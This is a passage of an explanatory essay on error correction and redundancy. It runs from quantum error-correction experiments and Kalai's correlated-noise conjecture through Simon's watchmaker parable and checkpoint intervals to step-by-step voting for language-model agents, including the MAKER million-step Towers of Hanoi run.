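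The most complete system so far, described in *Architectural mechanisms of a universal fault-tolerant quantum computer* (2025), used up to 448 neutral atoms. It combined below-threshold correction with fault-tolerant gates in circuits with dozens of layers of correction (Harvard Gazette's *A potential quantum leap* (2025)). Dolev Bluvstein, the paper's lead author, considers the design scalable in concept but says many technical challenges remain before a machine with millions of qubits can be built.

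Superconducting chips have also progressed from storing logical qubits to performing gates on them. A common method is lattice surgery, which joins two patches of surface code by measuring parities across their shared border and then separates them. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026) built a processor at Zhejiang University that uses this method, described in *A superconducting surface-code processor with lattice-surgery logical operations*. *Surface code logical operations on a superconducting quantum processor* (2026) reports using similar methods on a 107-qubit chip to perform logical controlled-NOT, Hadamard and phase gates. The chip measured syndromes throughout, and the researchers did not discard runs in which something had gone wrong. An ordinary computer can efficiently simulate circuits that contain only these three gates. A quantum computer that can run every quantum computation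 needs another gate, which usually comes from magic states.

IBM and the University of Chicago ran a much larger logical circuit, with 70 logical qubits, 2,415 two-qubit operations and 468 of the harder gates. IBM (2026) reports effective error rates ten times lower than those of the physical qubits. The circuits had a special structure that let the researchers detect errors. Detection alone cannot support arbitrarily long computations because, by the product rule, the share of runs without a detected error shrinks exponentially with the computation's length.

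By November 2026, error correction had operated below the threshold on superconducting circuits, neutral atoms and trapped ions, and logical gates had worked under continuous correction. No group had yet combined many logical qubits, a complete set of gates and the error rates below 10⁻¹⁰ that many applications need, according to Google's paper.

### A floor set by rare bursts

Testing such low error rates directly would take too long with today's surface codes. Google therefore also tested repetition codes, which protect against only one kind of flip but suppress it much more strongly with the same number of qubits. On the 72-qubit chip, the team ran a distance-29 repetition code for 20 billion cycles, or about five and a half hours.

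Up to distance 11, each increase of two in distance reduced the error rate by a factor of 8.4. Beyond distance 15, the improvement slowed, and the error rate levelled off at about 10⁻¹⁰ per cycle. If the original trend had continued, the seven steps from distance 15 to 29 would have reduced the error rate by a factor of almost three million.

Six large error bursts caused the failures at the highest distances. They occurred about once an hour, or once every three billion cycles. Each raised the error rate of around 30 neighbouring qubits at the same time and faded over roughly 400 microseconds, affecting hundreds of cycles. The researchers did not know what caused the bursts.

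A simple formula describes the effect. If independent errors defeat a code with probability *A*/Λ^(*d*/2), and a common cause defeats it with probability *q* whatever its size, the total error rate is about

*A*/Λ^(*d*/2) + *q*

Increasing the code distance shrinks only the first term. In small codes, that term is much larger than the second, so early improvements don't indicate how low the error rate can go. Likewise, when language-model calls share a cause of error, the early gains from adding votes don't indicate how low the error rate of the vote can go.

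Engineers can sometimes lower such a floor by removing its cause. Google's previous chips had a floor of about one in a million, caused by high-energy impacts about every ten seconds. Changing the design of the chip's superconducting junctions largely solved that problem, which allowed the team to see the rarer bursts.

Milder correlations also matter. Google estimates that leakage and unwanted interactions between qubits account for 17% of the effects that limit Λ, and expects that share to grow as other errors become rarer. Removing leakage from the data qubits reduced the number of detected errors by 12% but raised Λ by 35%. A component's average error rate can therefore be a poor predictor of how well redundancy will work.

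### Kalai's objection

The mathematician Gil Kalai has argued since 2005 that quantum noise may be correlated in a way that defeats error correction. *The Fully Depolarizing Noise Conjecture for Entangled Physical States* (Kalai, 2026) gives the current version of his conjecture, which is that whenever two physical qubits are entangled, noise has some probability *t* of replacing their joint state with a completely random one. He expects *t* to be comparable to the rate at which an ordinary two-qubit gate has this effect.

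This is uncontroversial for two qubits that have just passed through the same gate. Kalai extends it to qubits that have never interacted directly. Suppose qubits 1 and 3 each interact with qubit 2, and measuring qubit 2 then leaves 1 and 3 entangled. If each gate independently wipes its own two qubits with probability *t*, noise strikes qubits 1 and 3 together in this sense only if both gates fail, which happens with probability *t*². For a *t* of 0.5%, that is 0.0025%, whereas Kalai predicts a probability close to 0.5%.

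The difference is decisive for large codes, because nearly all their qubits are entangled with one another or can become entangled when the rest are measured. In a model by Kalai, each pair of qubits is undamaged with probability 1 − *t*, and otherwise it is equally likely that only the first is damaged, only the second, or both. He proves that the probability of at least a quarter of all the qubits failing together is then at least about 0.22*t*, however many qubits there are. If errors were independent, this probability would fall exponentially as the code grows. Under Kalai's conjecture, these failures would prevent the code's error rate from falling far below that of a single gate.

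Several theorems show that fault tolerance can survive correlated noise if the correlations weaken fast enough. Aharonov, Kitaev and Preskill, in *Fault-tolerant quantum computation with long-range correlated noise*, proved a threshold theorem for qubits that all interact with one another constantly, if the total unwanted influence on each qubit is small. *Hamiltonian Formulation of Quantum Error Correction and Correlated Noise* (2007) shows that, on a flat chip, this requires the interaction to fall faster than the inverse square of the distance between qubits. The number of qubits at a given distance grows in proportion to that distance, so otherwise the total influence would increase without limit as the chip grew. Preskill's *Sufficient condition on noise correlations for scalable quantum computing* (2012), which Kalai's earlier work partly prompted, extends the approach to noise that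 acts on many qubits at once.

Kalai accepts these theorems but doubts that nature meets their conditions, specifically the rapid decline they require. Critics reply that noise cannot detect whether two qubits are entangled. Kalai answers that it doesn't have to, because the processes that create entanglement would also create the correlated noise. He proposes no mechanism for this. He says that he originally looked for a condition that would make error correction fail, and that he did not regard the conjecture alone as a reason for others to change their minds.

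The experiments are relevant to the conjecture but have not tested it directly. Google's bursts are damaging correlated errors, but they occur once in billions of cycles, far less often than gates fail. They also appeared in repetition codes, which can store a definite 0 or 1 without lasting entanglement, so they are weak evidence either way.

The surface-code and colour-code results are more relevant because those codes depend on entanglement. Robin Blume-Kohout of Sandia National Laboratories, who was not involved in Quantinuum's study, described its logical qubit as nearly 100 times better than its physical ones, which implies a physical error rate of about 5 in 10,000. If *t* were that high, then under Kalai's model at least ten of the 37 data qubits would fail together about once in 8,400 rounds. A distance-7 code is only guaranteed to correct up to three errors. Even if half of these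 joint failures did no harm, the logical error rate would be about twelve times the reported one.

This rough estimate counts against the strongest form of the conjecture but does not refute it. The relevant *t* is only one part of the total physical error rate, and Kalai requires it only to be comparable to the gates' error rate. He is also sceptical of experimental claims in general. He sees no conclusive evidence that experiments have achieved even a 20-qubit sampling task, which he considers much easier than building good logical qubits.

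The experiments have established that noise in several kinds of hardware is independent enough for redundancy to work up to distance 7. It is still unknown whether this continues to the distances of 20 or more that useful computations would need.

Kalai proposes a more direct test on three qubits. Experimenters would entangle two of them through the third, repeat the operation on sixteen different input states, and estimate how often noise affects both at once. If that rate is close to *t*² instead of *t*, the conjecture fails for that device. Current machines could run the test, though Kalai concedes that experimenters have little interest in it because they think the effect is very unlikely.

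## Stable subassemblies and checkpoints

The machines described so far keep several copies of their data and repair the copies as they run. A designer can instead keep a single copy, save finished work at intervals and, after a failure, redo only what was unfinished. Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) uses a parable about two watchmakers to show how much work this can save. Simon wanted to explain why so many natural systems consist of parts within parts, but the same arithmetic governs how often a supercomputer should save its state and how often an agent should check its work.

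### Tempus and Hora

Tempus and Hora both make watches with 1,000 parts, and customers keep phoning them. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer, it falls to pieces and he has to start again. Hora first builds subassemblies of ten parts that stay together when he puts them down. He joins ten of these into a larger subassembly, and ten of the larger ones make a watch. A phone call therefore undoes only the assembly he is working on. For each watch, he completes 100 + 10 + 1 = 111 assemblies of ten pieces each.

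Simon supposes that the phone rings during any one placement with probability *p* = 1%. Let *Sₖ* be the expected number of placements, including interrupted ones, that it takes to complete an assembly of *k* pieces. The last piece needs 1/(1 − *p*) attempts on average, and before each attempt the watchmaker has to put the other *k* − 1 pieces in place. So

*Sₖ* = (*Sₖ*₋₁ + 1)/(1 − *p*), with *S*₀ = 0

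and the solution is

*Sₖ* = ((1 − *p*)⁻ᵏ − 1)/*p*

| | Tempus | Hora |
|---|---|---|
| Pieces per assembly | 1,000 | 10 |
| Assemblies per watch | 1 | 111 |
| Placements per watch without phone calls | 1,000 | 1,110 |
| Placements per watch with phone calls | 2,316,257 | 1,174 |

Tempus does about 1,970 times as much work per watch. Saltzer (1996) gives this derivation to MIT students in *Suggestions for classroom discussion of* Simon's paper and credits it to Tom Leighton.

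Simon's own figure was about 4,000, which he got by multiplying three ratios. Hora has to complete 111 times as many assemblies, Tempus needs about 20,000 times as many attempts per completed assembly, and Tempus loses 20 times as much work per phone call (100 placements against 5). The first two ratios are right, but the third should use placements per attempt instead of placements lost per call. Hora loses about five placements when the phone rings, but nine in ten of his attempts finish without a call and take the full ten placements. His average attempt therefore takes 9.6 placements, and the third ratio should be about 10.5. Saltzer reports that Nancy Lynch pointed out the error, and he credits Simon with an intuition that was off by only a factor of two. The 4,000 figure also appears in Simon's book *The Sciences of the Artificial*, in a passage that Hapgood's *simons watchmakers and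 the future of courseware* (2016) quotes.

Hora's method requires 110 extra placements to join the subassemblies, so Tempus would be faster if the phone rang less often than about once every 4,800 placements.

### Near-decomposability

Hora can put a subassembly down because its parts hold one another in place without help from the rest of the watch. Simon calls a system *nearly decomposable* if the interactions between its subsystems are weak, though not negligible, compared with the interactions inside them. A table of the interaction strengths between every pair of parts, with the parts grouped by subsystem, makes this exact. In a nearly decomposable system, the large numbers all lie in square blocks along the diagonal, and every number outside them is below some small limit.

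His example is a building whose outer walls let no heat through. The walls between rooms insulate well, but the partitions between cubicles within a room insulate badly. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, the temperature within each room evens out in hours. The rooms take days to reach a common temperature, and in the meantime one temperature reading per room describes the building well enough. In general, each subsystem behaves nearly independently in the short run, and in the long run it depends on the others only through an aggregate, such as a room's average temperature. An agent's task has this property if each call can work from a brief summary of what the other calls produced.

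Simon concedes that such systems are "vanishingly few" among all imaginable ones, but argues that they are common in nature because hierarchies are the complex forms that have had time to evolve.

The main weakness of the parable is that it takes the subassemblies for granted. It assumes a watch already designed to divide into stable groups of ten that fit together. Simon acknowledges in a footnote that the watchmakers' parts "come together in the right order", and says it is unclear whether this or a random search for the right combination is the better model for biological evolution. He also warns readers not to take the number seriously for biology, though he thought his assumptions understated the advantage of hierarchy. A complex system could also pass through stable stages without being assembled from separate modules, as Stuart Kauffman's models of genetic networks describe.

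Saltzer finds no arguments against hierarchy in Simon's paper, so he supplies several. A hierarchical design may need more components, rule out a function that the system needs, or adapt badly to new circumstances. The right hierarchy can also be very hard to find among thousands of equally plausible wrong ones. He reads Simon's thesis as a claim about which systems survive as they grow more complex, not as advice to begin with a hierarchy. Knowing that well-divided systems survive is not enough to decide where to divide an agent's task, and pieces divided in the wrong places may each look finished but not fit together.

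### Errors that go unnoticed

In the parable, a watchmaker always notices the damage from a phone call, because the unfinished work falls apart. If the phone never rang but 1% of placements went wrong unnoticed, Tempus would make a faultless watch 0.004% of the time, as the product rule predicts. Hora would make one only 0.0014% of the time, because his 110 extra placements are further chances to go wrong. Stable subassemblies limit how much work is lost once someone notices a failure, but they don't stop an unnoticed wrong part from being built into larger assemblies.

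But if Hora tests each finished assembly without error and discards the faulty ones, every watch is faultless. He then needs about 1,227 placements and 123 tests per watch.

Simon's second example, a safe, depends on a signal of this kind. The safe has ten dials with 100 settings each, and a burglar who tries combinations blindly needs about 50 billion billion attempts on average. If the safe is defective and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the burglar can set the dials one at a time, which takes about 50 attempts per dial, or 500 in total. Simon argues that the clicks play the same role in problem solving as stable subassemblies do in watchmaking, because a partial result helps only if the solver can recognise it as progress. A mathematician or a language model has to find or build a signal that identifies such progress.

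### The Young–Daly rule

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a program's state from which the program can restart. Checkpoints are the standard protection against crashes on supercomputers. *A survey on checkpointing strategies* (Bautista-Gomez, Benoit and colleagues) reports that a single processor may run for years without failing, but a program that uses a large share of the machine is typically interrupted by a failure every few hours. With 10,000 processors that each fail once in ten years, the mean time between failures is 8.8 hours.

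Frequent checkpoints waste time on saving, and rare ones waste time on repeating lost work. Let *C* be the time a checkpoint takes, *W* the working time between checkpoints and *M* the mean time between failures. Saving wastes a fraction of about *C*/*W*. A failure strikes, on average, halfway through a segment and so destroys *W*/2 of work, which wastes a fraction *W*/(2*M*). The sum

*C*/*W* + *W*/(2*M*)

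is smallest when the two terms are equal, which gives

*W* = √(2*CM*)

This is the Young–Daly rule, which J. W. Young published in 1974 and John Daly later refined. If a checkpoint takes five minutes on the machine above, the program should save its state about every 72 minutes, and it will spend about 14% of its time saving and redoing lost work.

The rule is an approximation for checkpoints that take little time compared with the interval between them. It also assumes that failures are equally likely at every moment. Records of real machines often show more failures early in a run than late, in which case the intervals should lengthen as the run goes on. No one knows the best schedule for such failures, but Bautista-Gomez and colleagues consider the Young–Daly interval good enough in many situations. Large machines also use several levels of checkpoint, much as Hora uses several sizes of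 subassembly. They save often to fast memory, which protects against small faults, and less often to remote disks, which survive the loss of a processor.

For an agent, checks and repeated work can both be measured in steps. If a check takes as much work as two steps and the error rate is 1% per step, errors are 100 steps apart on average, and the rule gives an interval of √(2 × 2 × 100) = 20 steps. The checks and the repeated work would each add about 10% more steps.

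That calculation treats a wrong answer like a crash, which stops the program at once. But an agent can usually carry on after a wrong answer, and if it then saves its state without checking it, a restart will restore the error. The agent therefore has to check its state before each save, and it detects an error only at that check. By then it has run the whole segment instead of half of it, so a 20-step segment is too long.

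### A checkpoint law for agents

Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, derive the best interval between checks for an agent that has to carry out *n* steps in sequence. Each step is wrong with probability *e*, and no later step undoes an error. After every *k* steps, a verifier examines the result, which takes the equivalent of *c* steps. If it finds an error, the agent returns to the last accepted checkpoint and repeats the segment.

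One attempt at a segment costs *k* + *c* and succeeds with probability (1 − *e*)ᵏ, so the agent needs (1 − *e*)⁻ᵏ attempts on average. With *n*/*k* segments and a verifier that never errs, the expected cost is

T(*k*) = (*n*/*k*)(*k* + *c*)(1 − *e*)⁻ᵏ

The interval that minimises it is

*k*\* = ½(√(*c*² + 4*c*/*β*) − *c*), where *β* = −ln(1 − *e*)

When checks take little work and errors are rare, this is close to √(*c*/*e*). The Young–Daly rule would give √(2*c*/*e*), but the factor of 2 drops out here because each error means redoing a whole segment. With *c* = 2 and *e* = 1%, the best interval is about 13 steps.

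| Steps between checks | Cost per step of the task |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.03 |
| 5 | 1.47 |
| 13 | 1.31 |
| 20 | 1.34 |
| 50 | 1.72 |
| 100 | 2.79 |
| 1,000 | 23,200 |

An interval of 20 steps requires only 2% more work than the best interval, so a designer doesn't need to know the error rate precisely. Much longer intervals are ruinous because errors keep destroying work before it can be saved, just as interruptions keep destroying Tempus's unfinished watches.

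The computation needed per step does not depend on the length of the task. The method works for any error rate below 100%, so it has no threshold, but it needs more computation as the error rate rises. Both properties depend on the perfect verifier, just as Moore and Shannon's result for relay networks depends on perfect wiring. Zhao and colleagues prove that, for some tasks, an agent that has no signal of correctness and can only sample repeatedly at each step before moving on needs a number of calls that grows as *n* log *n*. A perfect check at each step removes the logarithmic factor. If the verifier sometimes accepts wrong work, the risk of failure again grows with the number of steps.

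The square root depends on how the time needed for a check varies with the length of the segment. Running a program's test suite takes about as long whether the agent has changed ten lines or a hundred, but a reviewer who has to read every intermediate step needs more time for a longer segment. If checking time is proportional to the number of steps, waiting saves no checking time and puts more work at risk, so the agent should check every step.

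Combining frequent light checks with occasional thorough ones can be better than using either alone. In an example by Zhao and colleagues, 5% of steps go wrong. If a step is one unit of work, a light check takes 0.2 units but makes some mistakes, and a perfect check takes 2 units. With only perfect checks, the best policy takes 1.81 units per step. With only light checks, two on every step, the work falls to 1.63 units per step, but the run may still fail up to 5% of the time. With one light check per step and a perfect check every 51 steps, the work is 1.41 units per step and the final result is always right.

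The law is useful even if errors aren't independent. If the probability of an error at each step stays between two limits, whatever happened earlier, the expected amount of work lies between the amounts for those two error rates. The limits must also hold after every return to a checkpoint, which rules out a step where the model makes the same mistake every time and the agent would retry forever. The agent must also be able to undo what it has done since the checkpoint, which is possible for files it has saved but not for an email it has sent.

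### The test on GPT-6 Astra

Zhao and colleagues tested the law on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with chains of 16 arithmetic steps. At each step the model multiplied a number by one constant, added another and kept the last 16 digits of the result. It got 4.9% of the steps wrong in separate calibration runs, and the researchers used that rate to make their predictions before the test. Without checks, 51 of 100 chains came out right, compared with a predicted 45%.

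They then had a program check each segment and counted each check as 1, 4 or 16 model calls. The total number of calls was lowest with intervals of 4, 8 and 16 steps respectively, as predicted. The last match is weaker evidence than it looks, because when a check counts as 16 calls, the formula's totals for intervals of 8 and 16 steps are within half a percent of each other. The number of attempts per segment is more informative.

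| Steps between checks | Attempts per segment, predicted | Attempts per segment, measured |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.051 | 1.049 |
| 4 | 1.222 | 1.208 |
| 16 | 2.230 | 2.083 |

The final test used a rule fixed in advance to choose between no checks, repeated sampling, checks on every step, checks on segments, and checks on both steps and segments. The aim was to fail on at most 10% of chains while using the fewest model calls. Each check counted as 0.874 calls, based on the tokens GPT-6 Astra itself uses for a yes-or-no check. The rule selected a check every four steps. On 100 new chains, this policy used the fewest calls of those that met the target, with one failure and an average of 25.2 calls, exactly as predicted, compared with 16 calls for an unchecked chain.

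These results depend on the checking program, which computed the correct answer itself by combining a segment's constants into a single multiplication and addition. The researchers did not count this computation in the agent's total work, and they present the test as conditional on such a check. The test shows that the formula can choose a good interval when a reliable check exists and takes a fixed amount of work. Someone with this program would not need the model, and for most tasks that people give to agents, nobody has a check as good.

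The errors were also less regular than the formula assumes. Some numbers in the chains produced far more wrong answers than others, and a single error rate did not describe repeated samples well. The predictions of how much work the agent would need were still accurate. With a check after every step, the agent needed hardly more than one attempt on average, so it cannot have got stuck on the same step often.

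In another experiment, the model checked its own work. The researchers linked competition problems from MATH-500 into 70 chains of 16, with each problem needing the answer to the one before. When GPT-6 Astra solved a whole chain in a single call, it got the final answer right for 65 chains. When it solved one problem per call, seeing only what that problem required, and another call accepted or rejected each answer, it got all 70 right. This used 3,217 input tokens per chain, compared with 1,311 for the single call. The difference of five chains could still be due to chance (p ≈ 0.06 on an exact test), and the experiment does not separate the effect of the checks from that of the shorter steps.

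## Voting on every step: the million-step demonstration

An agent that has no program to check its work can still sample each step several times and compare the answers. Meyerson and colleagues tested this in November 2025 with a system called MAKER, which cuts a task into the smallest possible steps, discards suspicious answers and takes a vote among the rest. MAKER used gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, and completed a puzzle of more than a million moves without an error.

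### One call per move

The Towers of Hanoi puzzle has three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *d* disks takes 2ᵈ − 1 moves, so 20 disks take 1,048,575.

Language models had done badly at this puzzle when they had to write out every move in a single response. Leading models in an earlier Apple study failed completely beyond about eight disks, or 255 moves, according to *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), a summary by Cognizant, whose AI lab built MAKER with the University of Texas at Austin. The Alignment Forum post *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* reports that giving those models the correct algorithm did not seem to help.

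MAKER makes a separate call for each move. The prompt contains the rules of the puzzle, the previous move, the current position of the disks and a strategy that works for any even number of disks:

- If the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, move the smallest disk one peg clockwise.
- If it did, make the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk where it is.

The model must return the next move and the resulting position. Software then passes the position that wins the vote to the next call, which receives no other information from earlier steps. Meyerson and colleagues use the term "microagent" for a model call limited in this way to one small step.

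The narrow context also greatly reduces the total input. If every call included all the earlier moves, the total would grow with the square of the number of steps, to about 550 billion moves for 20 disks. Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra on chains of 16 mathematics problems. Calls that received the full history used 35,124 input tokens per chain, about eleven times as many as the checked calls that received only what they needed.

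Before counting votes, software discards any response that is longer than 750 tokens or has the wrong format. The move must consist of three whole numbers, and the position must contain each disk from 1 to 20 exactly once. The software does not check whether the move is legal. Meyerson and colleagues call this filter red-flagging. They expect a model whose reasoning has gone wrong to ramble or break the format, and one of their sample responses does both. The model treated disk 2 as movable from underneath disk 1, counted three legal moves where the strategy should leave only one, and repeated the same arguments until it reached a limit of 2,048 tokens.

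### First-to-ahead-by-*k* voting

MAKER keeps sampling responses for each step until one answer leads every other by *k* votes. Two responses count as the same answer only if both the move and the new position match exactly.

Suppose there are only two possible answers and errors are independent. Each sample is right with probability *p*, which is 1 minus the component error rate. With each sample, the right answer's lead goes up by one with probability *p* and down by one with probability 1 − *p*. This is the gambler's ruin problem, in which a gambler bets one coin per round until he is *k* coins ahead or behind.

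The chance of success follows from pairing each possible race with its mirror image:

1. If the right answer wins after *j* wrong votes, it has received *j* + *k* right ones. That sequence of votes has probability *p*^(*j*+*k*) × (1 − *p*)^*j*.
2. Reversing every vote gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins. It has probability *p*^*j* × (1 − *p*)^(*j*+*k*).
3. The first sequence is therefore (*p*/(1 − *p*))ᵏ times as probable as the second. This ratio does not depend on *j*, so it also holds for all the races together.
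4. The race ends sooner or later, so the two probabilities of winning add up to 1.

The right answer therefore wins with probability

P(right answer wins) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ)

Because *j* drops out, a win by 10 votes to 7 is just as likely to be correct as a win by 3 to 0. *Optimal Bayesian Stopping for Efficient Inference of Consistent LLM Answers* (2026) derives the same property. The weight of evidence for one answer over another is their difference in votes multiplied by log(*p*₁/*p*₂), where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the probabilities of the two leading answers. It is therefore natural to stop voting once one answer has a fixed lead.

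Stopping at a fixed lead also uses fewer samples than a vote of fixed size, because easy steps finish early. If 10% of samples are wrong and a million steps must all succeed with 95% probability, a majority vote needs 29 samples at every step, while first-to-ahead-by-*k* voting needs about 10 on average.

A designer who fixes the number of votes in advance can also save samples. *From Discovery to Decision* (2026) gives a rule for stopping once the remaining votes cannot change the winner. At 6 to 1 with three votes left, for example, the agent can stop. The rule doesn't require knowing the right answer, but it gives the same answer as the full vote, even when that answer is wrong.

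### How many votes a million steps need

For a task of *n* steps, the chance that every vote goes right is the single-step probability raised to the power *n*. If the run may fail with probability at most δ, the smallest sufficient lead is

*k* = ln((1 − δ)^(−1/*n*) − 1) / ln((1 − *p*)/*p*), rounded up

For small δ this is close to ln(*n*/δ) / ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). With a million steps and a δ of 5%, the numerator is about 16.8. When *p* is 0.99, the denominator is ln 99, or about 4.6. The result is 3.65, which rounds up to a lead of 4.

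| Probability *p* that a sample is right | Lead *k* for a million steps | Average votes per step | Lead *k* for a billion steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 3 | 3.0 | 4 |
| 0.99 | 4 | 4.1 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 10 | 11 |
| 0.6 | 42 | 210 | 59 |

Each step takes about *k*/(2*p* − 1) votes on average, because each vote adds an average of 2*p* − 1 to the lead. Since *k* grows with the logarithm of *n*, the total number of calls grows as *n* ln *n*. If the votes on each step run in parallel, the waiting time grows only in proportion to *n*.

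The amount of work also depends on how many steps the designer gives to each call. If a call covers *m* steps, its response is entirely right with probability *p*ᵐ. Meyerson and colleagues assume that its strongest rival differs from the right response in a single step, and so has probability *p*^(*m*−1) × (1 − *p*). The odds between these two are the same as before, so the necessary lead hardly changes. But most long responses match neither of them and do not help to settle the vote. Only a fraction *p*^(*m*−1) of the samples are useful, and the total work is roughly proportional to

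*n* × *k* / (*p*^(*m*−1) × (2*p* − 1))

The work per useful vote grows exponentially with *m*. If *p* is 0.99, putting 100 steps in one call multiplies it by 2.7, and putting in 1,000 multiplies it by about 23,000.

The penalty is small as long as a call covers far fewer steps than the model typically completes between errors. At an error rate of 0.1%, ten steps per call would waste less than 1% of the samples. The formula also assumes that the work of a call is proportional to its number of steps, but every call also has to read the instructions. A few steps per call could therefore take less computation overall than one step per call, if the longer answers don't make the model less accurate.

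### The run

Before the run, Meyerson and colleagues measured models' error rates on random steps from the puzzle. They could do this because the strategy determines every step's right answer in advance. Each model's error rate hardly changed as they added disks. Models that reason at length before answering offered no advantage for their price. OpenAI's o3-mini made the fewest errors among the company's models, but gpt-4.1-mini had by far the lowest expected price for the whole task. The open model gpt-oss-20B was cheaper still, but its hosting service was less reliable.

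The measurements gave a *k* of 3. For each step, MAKER took one sample at temperature 0, to include the model's most probable answer, and the others at 0.1. All 1,048,575 accepted moves were correct. After the first three rounds of voting, the number of undecided steps fell exponentially, as the theory predicts, so almost all the calls were made in those first rounds. The run would also have succeeded under a simpler rule that accepts the first answer to receive three votes.

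The errors were not fully independent, however. Before the run, the researchers sampled the same 10,000 steps twice and found none that went wrong both times. This was weak evidence of independence, because at an error rate of one in a thousand, independent errors would produce an average of only 0.01 double errors in 10,000 steps, and the sample could easily have missed a small group of unusually difficult steps. Meyerson and colleagues calculated that independent errors would produce one or two double errors at most over the full puzzle, but they found many more among the first two votes on each step when they accepted long responses and repaired faulty formatting.

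Red-flagging removed some of these double errors. Responses longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. These long responses were so rare that discarding them barely changed the average error rate or the necessary lead. It reduced double errors much more, because a model that fails a step once is likely to fail it again.

Step 10,241 came closest to failing and took 18 votes. The prompt lists the disks on each peg from bottom to top, and one peg held disks 14, 11, 10 and so on down to 2. In the wrong responses the paper reproduces, the model mistook disk 14 for the top disk and moved disk 13 onto that peg. At least eight of the 18 votes must have been wrong for the vote to last that long. If errors were independent and occurred once in a thousand samples, the chance of this happening anywhere in the run would be less than one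 in a trillion.

The wrong votes also split, because two groups of responses made the same illegal move but wrote down different positions, and MAKER counted them as separate answers. Both positions had a larger disk on top of a smaller one, which a few lines of code could have detected. When more samples were taken after the decision, the right answer's lead kept growing.

Such steps barely show in an average error rate. If a single step in the million had a *p* of 0.6, voting until one answer led by three would pick the wrong answer 23% of the time, and that step alone would cut the run's chance of success to about 77%. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt between samples to make errors less alike.

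### A threshold of one half

MAKER's formula has the form of a threshold theorem. If the probability *p* of a correct vote is above ½ at every step and errors are independent, roughly ln(*n*/δ) votes per step are enough for a task of any length *n* and any tolerated probability of failure δ. The threshold for the component error rate is ½, three times von Neumann's limit of 1/6.

MAKER uses an ordinary program, which is practically error-free, to count the votes and store the winner, whereas von Neumann's construction uses noisy gates, which add errors with every vote. A successful vote in MAKER leaves a single position with no errors in it, while von Neumann's bundles always contain some wrong wires.

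With more than two possible answers, *p* can be below ½, as long as no single wrong answer is as likely as the right one. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 40% and four wrong answers have 15% each. Most samples are wrong, but requiring a lead of 19 votes at each step still gives at least a 95% chance of getting all million steps right. If all the wrong samples agreed, more votes would make the wrong answer more likely to win.

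No cleverer way of combining samples can do much better. Zhao and colleagues put a figure on the *n* log *n* calls that some tasks require when an agent can only sample each step. If γ is the difference in probability between the right answer and the likeliest wrong one, such tasks need at least

(*n*/(4γ²)) × ln(*n*/(8δ))

calls on average. For a *p* of 0.6 with two possible answers, γ is 0.2, and a million steps at 95% need at least about 92 calls per step. First-to-ahead-by-*k* voting uses 210. The γ² in the formula means that halving the advantage of the right answer roughly quadruples the number of calls.

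The theorem for MAKER is simpler than those for circuits, because most of the difficulty in the circuit theorems comes from noisy correction. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) uses coding theory to analyse networks of agents and counts MAKER as a large-scale example of the same architecture. But the paper's theorems concern agents that can certify a claim without error, while MAKER votes over random samples that may be wrong. The paper calls the match "structural rather than mechanism-level", so the paper's guarantees do not carry over to MAKER.

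### When a model counts the votes

Exact matching works for comparing positions of 20 disks, but not for comparing summaries of a report or plans. Another language model usually has to judge whether differently worded answers mean the same thing. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes two errors such a judge can make. The judge can treat matching answers as different, which divides the votes for the right answer, or treat different answers as the same, which may count those votes toward a wrong one.

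The harm depends on where in the process the judge works. Suppose it assigns each sample to one of two answers and makes a mistake with probability *j*, independently each time. A vote is then right with probability

*p*′ = *p*(1 − *j*) + (1 − *p*)*j*

This stays above ½ whenever *p* is above ½ and *j* is below ½. Independent judging errors therefore make each vote less reliable but don't change the threshold. If *p* is 0.999 and the judge is wrong 6% of the time, a 95% chance of completing a million steps correctly requires a lead of 7 votes instead of 3.

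If one call instead judges all the answers to a step and picks the winner, the step fails at least as often as that call does, however many answers it reads. A judge that errs 0.7% of the time would make its first mistake after about 145 steps on average. Several judges can vote on the winner, with ordinary software counting the votes, but then their errors have to be independent. If models also counted the votes and stored the result, every component would be noisy, as in von Neumann's circuits. With three voters choosing between two answers, the limit on the error rate would fall from ½ to 1/6.

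The measured reliability of such judges varies with the kind of answer. In *KCSAT-ML* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5 judged whether answers to test questions matched a reference. On about 70,000 responses to questions with whole-number answers, it agreed with a simple matching program 99.3% of the time. GPT-5 accepted 351 answers that the program rejected, and rejected 132 that the program accepted. For short factual answers, *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation* cites audits that found an accuracy of about 94%. The most common mistake was splitting up wordy refusals.

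Grouping longer answers is harder. *How Well Do LLMs Reason with Noisy Evidence?* (2026) asked a model to score lists of five answers to the same question by how far the answers agreed in meaning. The model's score matched the human experts' score exactly on 66 of 100 lists and came within one point on 91. These figures use different measures and can't be compared directly, but even the best is far worse than the 5 errors in 100 million that a million-step task allows a single judge.

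Adding judges helps less than it would if their errors were independent. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) compared 32 models with human labels on three tests of how sentences relate to each other. All 32 models disagreed with the humans on 38, 8 and 4 items respectively, while independent errors would produce far fewer than one such item. Some of these items may be ambiguous, so the result does not establish that the models share a particular fault, but a vote among the judges would fail on them either way. The majority vote was better than the best single model on only one of the tests.

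Researchers sometimes let a model judge its own answers, as in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026). A misunderstanding by the model could then affect both its answers and its judgment of which ones agree.

Voting may improve open-ended text very little, even when software can group answers by meaning. Ahmed and Elafifi (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale*, took up to 64 samples per prompt from three small models. They grouped the samples using software that converts texts with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers, then returned the most typical answer from the largest group. With one of the models, this raised accuracy on 200 competition mathematics problems by 8.5 percentage points. On open-ended prompts, no model gained more than 0.3 points on a ten-point scale, because almost all the samples fell into one group. Raising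 the temperature produced more varied answers but lowered their quality by more than the vote could recover.

### What one run on a solved puzzle shows

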